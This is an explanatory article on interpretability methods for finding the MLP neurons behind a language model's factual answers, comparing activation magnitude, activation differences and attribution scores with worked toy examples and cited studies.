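# Finding the neurons behind a language model's factual answers: activation magnitude, activation differences and attribution scores

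## What a neuron contributes to a factual answer

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Given "The capital of Ireland is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Dublin". That answer comes from the combined effect of billions of numerical weights, which training adjusted until the model predicted its training text well. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what such networks compute internally, have tried to find which parts of a model produce factual answers. Much of this work concerns the neurons in the model's MLP layers. Researchers score every neuron and examine the ones that rank highest. What they find depends heavily on which score they use, because of the arithmetic within a single neuron.

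### The arithmetic of one neuron

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward layer. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 32 blocks, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

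Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "is" can reflect "capital" and "Ireland". An MLP layer processes each token position separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector already at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes layers as reading from it and writing to it. After the last block, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

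A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In the older and simpler design it has an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, both fixed once training ends. If $x$ is the residual stream as the layer receives it (after a rescaling step), then, leaving out constant terms,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad a_i(x) = f(k_i \cdot x).$$

The activation $a_i$ is a single number that measures how well $x$ matches $k_i$, after a nonlinear function $f$ that typically sets negative matches to zero or close to it. The neuron then adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. Since $v_i$ is the same for every prompt, only the amount added changes.

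Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four tokens. The logits start at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the first token a probability of 3 percent. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises that to 20 percent. Doubling the neuron's activation doubles the additions to 6 and 2, which raises the probability to 64 percent. But adding 6 to the first logit and 4 to the others gives the same 20 percent as adding 3 and 1, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So a neuron can have a large activation and a long output vector and still leave the probability of "Dublin" unchanged, if it raises the logits of "Dublin" and its competitors by the same amount. The effect also depends on what the rest of the model has already contributed, since the same addition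 changes the probabilities more when two candidates are close than when one is far ahead.

Recent models mostly use a gated design, in which each neuron has two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the version found in Llama and OLMo (Gemma's is a close variant):

$$a_i(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

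Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero, so the gate vector $g_i$ works roughly as a switch. When the switch is on, the product $u_i \cdot x$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and so can the activation. If the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector. In the toy case, subtracting 6 and 2 instead of adding them reduces the first token's probability to almost zero. A neuron whose output vector points towards "Dublin" can therefore raise the probability of that answer on one prompt and lower it on another.

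However, the sign of a gated neuron's activation shows which way the neuron pushes only when read together with its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ changes the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's behaviour the same. Swish also dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs, so a gate that is only just off lets through a small contribution of the opposite sign.

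In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in favour of treating single neurons as units worth ranking. Many researchers have held that models spread each concept over many neurons, and have trained auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to recover cleaner units. Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of units that preserve Llama-3.1-8B's choice between singular and plural verbs when all other units are set to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough, which is roughly as compact as the sets they found with sparse autoencoders. When they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as units instead of the activations, the sets were about a hundred times larger. Verb agreement is grammar and may be an easier case than factual recall. But on prompts that require going from a city to its state and then to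 the state's capital, they also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step, and could change the model's answer by manipulating them.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) sets out and tests one interpretation of the formula for the simple design. It calls a neuron's input vector a key and the output vector a value. The key detects a pattern in the text so far, and the value promotes tokens likely to follow that pattern. On this view, an MLP layer resembles a store of associations, in which a neuron might detect Ireland in the residual stream and write Dublin.

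Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. To test the keys, they sampled ten neurons from each layer, collected the 25 pieces of training text on which each neuron was most active, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow (one neuron's texts all ended in "substitutes"), while those in the upper layers were more often about meaning (for example, passages about television shows).

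The evidence on values is weaker. For each neuron, the team multiplied the output vector by the output embedding matrix to find the token it promotes most, then compared that token with the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger text. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate then rose to about 3.5 percent of neurons in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. The test is strict, since a value might promote several sensible continuations and still fail because its top token wasn't the one that occurred. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect a typical neuron to pair one recognisable pattern with one recognisable answer.

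If an MLP layer works as a memory, its output is usually a blend of hundreds of entries rather than a single one. On a typical input, between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer had activations above zero, or hundreds at a time. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the memory metaphor, presenting the MLP layer as a possible knowledge retrieval module.

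### Prompts that ask for facts

To search for the neurons behind a fact, researchers need prompts with known answers. These usually come from a database of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) wrote a sentence template for each relation, filled in the subject and left the object blank. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) turn the triple (Ireland, capital, Dublin) into the prompt "The capital of Ireland is __".

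A single template is risky, because a neuron that responds to the phrase "the capital of" will look relevant whether or not it has anything to do with Dublin. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations, or between eight and nine paraphrases per relation on average. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" are two prompts for the same fact. They found that BERT-large gave matching answers to a pair of paraphrases only 61 percent of the time, even when they restricted its answers to plausible objects. Dai and colleagues used 34 of ParaRel's relations, which gave them 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.

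These prompts have faults that matter for neuron rankings, and *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) lists several in the collection by Petroni and colleagues. The collection suits models like BERT, which fill a gap using the text on both sides, whereas today's models predict from left to right and need the answer at the end. It also allows only single-token answers, and the tokenizer of RoBERTa, a popular model, splits 88 percent of the names of UN member countries into several tokens. Its answers are also unbalanced. For the relation that places a location on its continent, the right answer is "Antarctica" 72 percent of the time, so a model can do well by guessing, and a search for the neurons behind its answers may find those that produce the guess.

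Question sets are the main alternative. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions built from triples of 16 relation types. It records each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views, so researchers can compare famous subjects with obscure ones, though some relations remain guessable (models often answer "red" when asked for a colour). TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, with far more varied wording.

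Looking for the neurons behind an answer makes little sense if the model doesn't rank that answer highly. Yu and Ananiadou took TriviaQA items whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and kept only those where the correct token was among the model's top ten and ranked above other words of its kind. This left 3,141 sentences for Llama-7B.

### Importance as the effect of removal

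The most direct way to say how much a neuron matters to an answer is to take it away. Run the model on the prompt and note the probability of "Dublin". Run it again with the neuron's activation set to zero and everything downstream recomputed. The neuron's importance for that answer on that prompt is the difference:

$$I_i = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt},\ a_i = 0).$$

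If setting the neuron's activation to zero lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.80 to 0.72, the neuron's importance is 0.08. A negative value means the neuron was lowering the answer's probability. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) call this method, zero-ablation, a classic form of causal attribution. Researchers also replace the activation with its value on a reference prompt, and some measure the change in log probability or in the gap between two logits.

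Removing a neuron also measures indirect effects, which the toy calculation with four tokens left out. A neuron's output vector contributes directly to the logits, but later layers also take it as input, so it can switch other neurons on or off. Kramár and colleagues separate the direct effect from the indirect one and note that the two can nearly cancel. A neuron in an early layer may be essential even if its output doesn't directly promote "Dublin", because it activates neurons whose output does.

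The definition doesn't account for redundancy. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from a mean starting value of 0.57, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. But removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so each would look unimportant if judged alone. If several neurons support "Dublin" in the same way, single removals will understate the contribution of each.

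Even with this limitation, removal would be the obvious way to rank neurons if it took little compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), and each removal requires a separate run of the model on each prompt. That may be manageable for one short prompt, but for as many prompts as Dai and colleagues used, it would take about 116 billion runs, counting only removals at the final token. Treating a neuron at each token position as a separate case, as Kramár and colleagues do, gives 2.7 billion cases for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Researchers therefore use scores that they can compute for all neurons at once, from a few runs or from the weights, and save removal for checking a short list.

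### Three questions a ranking might answer

Cheap scores differ in what they measure, and people use the resulting lists to answer at least three different questions.

- Which neurons are active on this prompt? One run of the model settles this, since the activations are there to be read. It leaves open whether the active neurons favour "Dublin", favour some other word or lift all candidates alike.
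- Which neurons affect this answer? This is the question that removal addresses. A neuron may pass the test for reasons that have little to do with Ireland: one that promotes city names in general would raise "Dublin" here and "Paris" after "The capital of France is".
- Which neurons hold the fact? A good candidate would matter across paraphrases of the Irish prompt and matter little for other capitals, and changing it would change what the model says about Ireland's capital while leaving other facts alone. Dai and colleagues had something like this in mind when they named their selected neurons "knowledge neurons".

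A good answer to one of these questions can be a poor answer to the next. The last question may have no answer in terms of individual neurons, because a model could spread a fact over many neurons that each serve other facts too, or keep part of it outside the MLP layers. Yu and Ananiadou conclude from their experiments that attention layers also store knowledge.

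## Ranking neurons by activation magnitude

The quickest way to rank neurons is by how active they are, on the assumption that the most active ones matter most. This method runs the model once on a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" and sorts the neurons by the absolute value of their activations at the last token. That one run scores every neuron, whereas testing neurons by removing them takes a separate run for each.

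The assumption has some basis, because a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the residual stream, and a larger activation means a larger addition. But the score measures only how much a neuron adds, and no version of it takes into account whether the addition favours "Dublin".

### Versions of the score

A bare activation has no fixed unit. Take a gated neuron, multiply its input vector $u_i$ by ten and divide its output vector $v_i$ by ten. Every activation is now ten times larger, yet the neuron adds exactly what it added before. An activation of 8 in one neuron and 0.8 in another could therefore stand for equal contributions. Multiplying by the length of the output vector solves this problem:

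$$s_i = |a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert.$$

This product is the length of the vector that the neuron adds, and the rescaling leaves it unchanged. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) uses it to find neurons involved in a model's safety behaviour. The paper combines the two quantities because activation alone shows how strongly a neuron responds to an input, while the length of the output vector alone shows how much the neuron could influence later layers if it did respond. It uses the product rather than gradient-based scores because the product doesn't depend on a particular target response, which makes neurons easier to compare across languages and datasets. That independence from the response is a reasonable choice for studying safety in many languages, but it's the method's main weakness for explaining why a model answered "Dublin".

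Researchers also average the score over many prompts. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, includes mean activation magnitude among its baselines, on the intuition that neurons with consistently large activations matter. A related baseline counts how often a neuron is active and disregards how strongly. Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues (2025), in *GLASS*, average a rescaled version:

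$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{|a_i(x)|}{\lVert a(x)\rVert + \epsilon}\right].$$

Here $a(x)$ is the vector of all activations in the neuron's layer for token $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the norm of $a(x)$ stops a few tokens with large activations across the whole layer from dominating the average, and puts layers on a more similar scale.

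The ranking depends heavily on which text the activations are averaged over. Averaging over paraphrases of the Irish prompt reduces the influence of any one wording, while averaging over general text gives a single list for the whole model, regardless of the question.

### Three neurons and two cities

Suppose that "Dublin" and "London" are the only candidates and start with equal logits. Three neurons then add to them.

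| Neuron | Activation | Added to Dublin's logit | Added to London's logit | Dublin's probability without this neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.62 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.88 |

With all three neurons in place, Dublin's logit is 6 and London's is 5.5. The gap of 0.5 gives Dublin a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 0.62. Neuron A contributes the most to the logits but doesn't change the gap, because it raises both logits by 4. B is the only neuron that supports the answer, and C works against it. Sorting by activation gives the order A, C, B, so B ranks last.

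Weighting each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector helps a little. If the neurons wrote only to the two logits, their output vectors would have lengths of about 0.7 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, and the products of activation and length would be 5.7, 2 and 1.5. B overtakes C, but A stays well ahead of both. Both rankings would also stay the same if the question were which neurons support "London", although the correct choice would then be C.

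A little algebra shows what the weighted score does and doesn't measure. Let $w_D$ and $w_L$ be the unembedding vectors for the two cities. Apart from the rescaling that the model applies before unembedding, neuron $i$ directly changes the gap between the logits by

$$a_i\, v_i \cdot (w_D - w_L) = a_i\,\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert w_D - w_L\rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the neuron's output vector and the direction that separates Dublin from London. The cosine can't exceed 1 in size, so $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$ sets a ceiling on the neuron's direct effect. A neuron with a tiny score can't do much directly, while one with a huge score might do anything from nothing up to the ceiling. This makes magnitude a better tool for ruling neurons out than for picking them.

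Most neurons probably have a much smaller direct effect on the answer than their activation magnitude would allow. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in absolute value. Output vectors aren't random, but this figure illustrates how easily a modestly active neuron whose output vector points toward the answer could have more effect than a very active one whose vector doesn't. A low activation can rule out only a large direct effect, because a small addition in an early layer can activate other neurons in later layers.

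### Where the errors come from

Neuron A might have an activation of 8 on the Irish prompt because its activation is about 8 on every prompt. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) examined the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh found seven neurons that were active on between 79 and 91 percent of tokens, counting a neuron as active when its activation exceeded 0.1 in magnitude. A neuron like that can rank high on a prompt about Ireland without responding to anything Irish. Averaging activations over general text makes this problem worse, because it favors neurons that are active everywhere.

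Other active neurons raise or lower all the plausible answers together. In the same layer, Balogh found five neurons that tend to be active together and push the prediction towards words such as "the", "in" and "and". On the 11 percent of tokens where this group is strongly engaged, it accounts for 54 percent of the length of the output that Balogh attributes to all the neurons. Yet zeroing all five raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by only 0.2 percent. Zeroing ten other neurons, which account for 23 percent and mostly suppress wrong candidates, raised it by 1.3 percent. Ranking the two groups by output size would therefore give the opposite order to ranking them by their effect on perplexity.

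The effect behind the 0.2 percent varied between tokens. Removing the five neurons made perplexity 2.4 percent worse on the less predictable tokens and 0.4 percent better on the more predictable ones. A push towards "the" can also matter for a factual prompt if "the" is a likely alternative to "Dublin", but it doesn't help explain why the model ranks "Dublin" above "London".

Neurons that promote competing answers pose a different problem, because they do respond to the content of the prompt. A question about a capital could well activate neurons that promote London, Belfast or Edinburgh, and these will tend to be more active on the Irish prompt than on a prompt about physics. Neuron C represents this group. Comparing its activation across unrelated prompts wouldn't distinguish it from a neuron that promotes the correct answer. Telling them apart requires some information about which answer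 each neuron's output promotes.

Taking the absolute value also discards the sign of the activation. Sorting by the raw number instead would put strongly negative neurons at the bottom, even when they contribute to the answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" through negative activations on two unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about who wrote a Gospel. The absolute value correctly counts such a neuron as active, but it also ranks activations of +5 and −5 equally, even though one pushes towards an answer and the other away from it.

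Finally, typical activation sizes differ between layers, so a single list sorted by $|a_i|$ can fill up with neurons from the layers with large activations. Weighting by output length removes the arbitrary units, but a vector of a given length may still have less effect in a late layer, where it is added to the accumulated output of earlier layers. The normalisation that Sattarifard and colleagues use makes activations comparable, but not necessarily their effects. Taking a fixed number of neurons from every layer instead prevents any layer from dominating, but it assumes that all layers deserve equal space on the list.

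### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Magnitude does much better when the aim is to preserve everything a model computes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this at the interpretability company Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. For every token, the team kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2 percent of these activations but raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 percent.

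Ranking neurons by activation magnitude can work because the layer's output is a sum over its neurons. Dropping some neurons changes that sum by a vector whose length is at most the total of $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$ over the dropped neurons, where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $v_i$ is its output vector. If we keep a fixed number of neurons, choosing those with the largest products minimizes this bound, and choosing those with the largest activations comes close if the output vectors have similar lengths. If the layer's output hardly changes, the logits of "Dublin", "London" and every other token hardly change either, so this ranking doesn't require choosing an answer in advance.

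Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is good evidence that a neuron's strong activations deserve more attention than its weak ones, but not that the more active of two neurons is more important.

The 320-neuron figure comes from one model and a favourable way of counting. The router excludes most of the model's neurons before the ranking begins, and the team left intact a shared expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a follow-up study of 23 open models, calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule once the shared expert is included. If all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 percent of them to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss.

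The follow-up then held the permitted rise at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share shrank.

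| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers show why a set of neurons can preserve a model's computation and still be of little help in finding a fact. If the neurons behind "Dublin" are among the 286,000 that the largest Gemma model needs for a token, the ranking has narrowed the search by a factor of about five. The set has to be large because it must also preserve the model's grammar, its handling of the topic and its estimates for every other word. Arora and colleagues preserved a choice between singular and plural verbs with roughly 200 neurons, which they selected using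 a gradient-based score aimed at that choice. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but scoring neurons for a specific choice clearly allows a shorter list.

The small rise in loss also doesn't guarantee that the model still gets every fact right. In the example with two cities, keeping only the two most active neurons would remove B and cut Dublin's probability to 0.18. Loss is an average over all tokens, and only some of them complete a fact, so a model could make some errors like this without much change in the loss.

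Sattarifard and colleagues found a related problem when trying to speed up models on phones. Existing methods use only the neurons that were most active on the prompt to write the reply. With short prompts and long replies, these were often the wrong neurons. The team let the model generate text from an empty prompt, ranked neurons by their average normalised activation over that text, and combined this ranking with the one from the prompt. With half the neurons switched off, this reduced perplexity in seven of the ten models tested, from 5.25 to 4.04 in Llama 3 8B, and increased it in the other three.

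When the answer is a single token, such as "Dublin", activations have little time to drift away from the prompt, so the problem with short prompts may not arise. The remedy is unsuitable here because it ranks neurons higher for being active on generic text. That helps a model write fluent paragraphs, but a search for neurons specific to Ireland should rank such neurons lower.

### An impact score that omits the answer

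Some magnitude scores have names that suggest more than the scores measure, such as the "impact" score in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026). The paper uses this score to choose training text. It selects the highest-scoring neurons in each layer for a document, then favours documents whose neurons overlap with those for examples of the target task.

The paper defines a neuron's impact as the length of the change in a weight matrix's output when one column of the matrix becomes zero. By default, the matrix is the up-projection, whose columns are the vectors $u_i$ in the gated formula. Zeroing column $i$ changes one number, from $u_i \cdot x$ to zero, so the definition reduces to

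$$\mathrm{Imp}_i(x) = |u_i \cdot x|.$$

Impact uses only $u_i \cdot x$, which is one of the two factors in a gated neuron's activation. If $u_i \cdot x$ is 10 and the gate's input is −8, the impact is 10, but the activation is about −0.03 because the gate is almost closed. The formula for impact also omits the neuron's output vector and the answer.

Even so, the score does track how much neurons affect the model's loss. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 500 samples. They ranked the neurons within each layer, divided the rankings into 122 groups of 50, switched off one group at a time across all layers and measured the absolute change in loss. Average impact and change in loss had a correlation of 0.71. Switching off the top 0.8 percent of neurons, about one group, changed the loss 159 times as much as switching off neurons from the middle of the ranking.

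The team used groups because switching off a single neuron changed the loss so little that noise hid the differences between neurons. The correlation therefore describes large groups of neurons, and one extreme group at the top may account for much of it. It also uses the absolute change in loss, so it doesn't separate neurons that help from neurons that hurt. The test didn't examine any particular fact.

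A second experiment with the same model shows how general the top-ranked neurons can be. The team switched off 20 neurons per layer, chosen by impact over 10,000 inputs, and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 36.3 percent to 0.3 percent. Switching off the same number at random lowered it by half a percentage point. Accuracy also collapsed on science questions, story endings and the interpretation of pronouns, so the TriviaQA result doesn't show that these neurons specifically hold trivia. TriviaQA probably fell furthest because the other tests are multiple choice, and a badly damaged model can still get some of those answers right by guessing.

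The effect also depends on which active neurons are switched off. Switching off fewer than 30 neurons in the whole model, chosen for their high average impact across inputs, lowered the average score over six tests by only 0.3 points. Switching off the same number, chosen by how much their impact differed between task examples and random text, did far more damage.

### Adding up neurons from the largest down

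Balogh used the length-weighted score in a test of whether an MLP layer retrieves facts at all. The test was again on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, with 160 prompts in 15 categories such as capitals, physics and music. Balogh had assigned 27 of the layer's neurons to named groups, including the always-on neurons and the ones that push the output towards "the". For each prompt, Balogh sorted the roughly 3,040 other neurons by $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, added up their contributions from the largest down, and checked where the correct answer ranked in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

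The correct answer reached the top ten on 18 of the 160 prompts, or 11 percent, and its median rank was about 1,900. When Balogh added the output vectors without multiplying them by their activations, the correct answer never reached the top ten. The successes were mostly phrases with few sensible endings, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten. "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for France and "Moscow" 33,592nd for Russia, though their baseline ranks on the same prompts were 5 and 7. Balogh concludes that the MLP strengthens or weakens candidates that attention has already supplied, rather than retrieving facts.

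The order in which we add the neurons changes the intermediate probabilities but not the final one, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Balogh deliberately chose a criterion that ignores the answer, and the example with two cities shows how this can mislead. If we add the neurons in order of activation, Dublin's probability is 0.50 after A, 0.18 after C and 0.62 after B. Someone who stopped after two neurons would conclude that the layer makes London more likely than Dublin. In order of weighted length, the sequence is 0.50, 0.88 and 0.62.

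The ordering matters if the ranks come from partial sums, in which large, generic contributions enter early and small, specific ones enter late, but not if they come from the full sum. Balogh doesn't say at what point in the process the reported ranks were read, so it's unclear how strong this evidence is.

Sorting neurons by how much they support the correct answer wouldn't be enough to show that the layer contains information about France. With about 3,000 neurons available, adding their contributions in order, starting with those that most support "Paris", would probably move "Paris" to the top either way. The same procedure might also move "Madrid" to the top if the neurons were sorted by their support for "Madrid". A fair test would repeat the procedure for wrong answers and compare how far each answer rises.

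Under any ordering, the sum leaves out the 27 named neurons, including the ten that mostly suppress wrong candidates, and lowering "London" can help "Dublin" as much as raising "Dublin" does. The sum also leaves out the residual stream that the layer adds to. A layer could decisively improve the odds of "Paris" over "Lyon" even if "Paris" does not outrank 50,000 other tokens in the layer's output. On the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model favours "moon" before the last MLP, moves towards "the" after the five generic neurons contribute, and returns to "moon" after the unnamed neurons contribute. Balogh saw this pattern on ten of twelve prompts. The pattern fits the claim that the layer strengthens an existing candidate, but it also shows that the unnamed neurons contribute to the right answer.

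Balogh also has evidence that doesn't involve magnitude. On 20 prompts, Balogh applied the gradient-based method of Dai and colleagues, as replicated in *Darkness Visible*, to the same layer and selected the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each fact. On average, 7.3 of them were among the 27 named neurons, and eight of the 27 were selected on at least 16 prompts. Zeroing the selected neurons raised the probability of the correct answer on 17 prompts, and the average change across all 20 was an increase of 8 percentage points. This supports the view that these particular neurons don't store the facts, regardless of the order in which they are added.

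All of this evidence comes from the last MLP layer of one small model. Balogh accepts earlier findings that MLP layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers, but argues that the last layer has a different function because the prediction is nearly complete by then. The residual stream that reaches the last layer contains the outputs of eleven earlier MLP layers and of the attention layers, so if "Paris" is already present, it could have come from either an MLP layer or an attention layer.

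## Ranking neurons by differences in activation

Ranking neurons by activation magnitude puts always-on neurons near the top for every prompt. Subtracting each neuron's activation on a reference text solves this problem. The score then measures how much more active the neuron is on "The capital of Ireland is" than on the reference text, so a neuron that is equally active on both scores zero. The choice of reference text matters a great deal because each choice removes different neurons from the list.

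### Formulas for the difference

Let $P$ be a set of prompts about the fact, such as paraphrases of the Irish prompt, and let $R$ be a set of reference prompts. The simplest score subtracts one mean activation from the other:

$$\Delta_i = \mu_{P,i} - \mu_{R,i}.$$

Like the raw activation, this difference has no fixed unit. Dividing by the neuron's usual variation removes the problem. Cohen's d, a common statistic for comparing two groups, uses the pooled standard deviation $s_i$, which combines the spread within $P$ and the spread within $R$:

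$$d_i = \frac{\mu_{P,i} - \mu_{R,i}}{s_i}.$$

A z-score instead compares the activation on a single prompt $x$ with the mean and standard deviation over the reference prompts:

$$z_i(x) = \frac{a_i(x) - \mu_{R,i}}{\sigma_{R,i}}.$$

A neuron with an activation of 2 on the Irish prompt, a reference mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a z-score of 4. An always-on neuron whose activation and reference mean are both 8 has a z-score of 0.

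Standardising discards the size of the change, though. A neuron that rises from 0.01 to 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.005, also scores 4, even though it adds almost nothing to the residual stream unless its output vector is very long. Multiplying $\Delta_i$ by the length of the output vector keeps the size of the change and makes it comparable across neurons, but the result no longer reflects how reliably the neuron separates the two sets.

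Other scores use only the order of the activations. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) sort all the prompts by a neuron's activation and compute average precision, which is 1 if every prompt of interest comes before every reference prompt. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) includes a related score, information gain, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the type of prompt.

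A gated neuron's activation can also become strongly negative in response to Ireland. Ranking by the absolute value of the difference keeps such a neuron on the list, while ranking by average precision on raw activations puts it at the bottom. The second ranking can therefore miss neurons that affect the output. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neurons with negative average activations on English text can help switch a model's output into or out of English.

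### Choosing the reference prompts

Add a fourth neuron, D, to the example with two cities. Its activation is 4 whenever the text mentions Ireland and 0 otherwise, and at 4 it adds 2 to the logits of both "Dublin" and "London". The four neurons might have these activations on four prompts:

| Neuron | Capital of Ireland | Capital of Japan | Currency of Ireland | A sentence about physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
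| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With the Japanese prompt as the reference, A and C score 0, B scores 2 and D scores 4. This ranking improves on activation magnitude, which put A first and B last. But it puts D first, even though removing D leaves Dublin's probability at 0.62 and removing B lowers it to 0.18. Weighting the scores by output length still puts D ahead of B, by 2.8 to 2. The difference measures how selectively a neuron responds to the prompts of interest, and a selective neuron may have no effect on the answer. Attribution patching addresses this by multiplying the difference by a gradient.

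The list depends on the reference. Using the physics sentence removes only A, so C scores 3 and ranks above B. Using the prompt about Ireland's currency removes A and D but leaves C in first place. Using both the Japanese prompt and the currency prompt, and keeping the smaller of each neuron's two differences, leaves only B on the list. Even this stricter score would keep a neuron that responds only to questions about Ireland's capital and raises the logits of all cities equally.

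Liu and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama-2 that respond to a relation, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother, whatever the subject. They studied 12 relations and used other relations as the reference. They counted the outputs of all three MLP weight matrices as neurons, which gave 835,584 in the 7-billion-parameter model. For most relations, zeroing the top 3,000 neurons lowered accuracy, even on facts about subjects that the team hadn't used in the search, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons changed little. This kind of search finds neurons for questions about capitals in general, and using the Japanese prompt as the reference would remove those neurons.

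Real prompt sets often differ in more ways than the researcher intends. The lists for "mother" and "father" in the same study shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons. The relations are similar, but the prompts also named many of the same people. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with neurons that earlier work had associated with particular languages. When they transcribed Hindi sentences into Latin letters, the search selected a largely different set of neurons. The supposed Hindi neurons depended heavily on the script, and comparing ordinary Hindi with ordinary English can't separate script from language.

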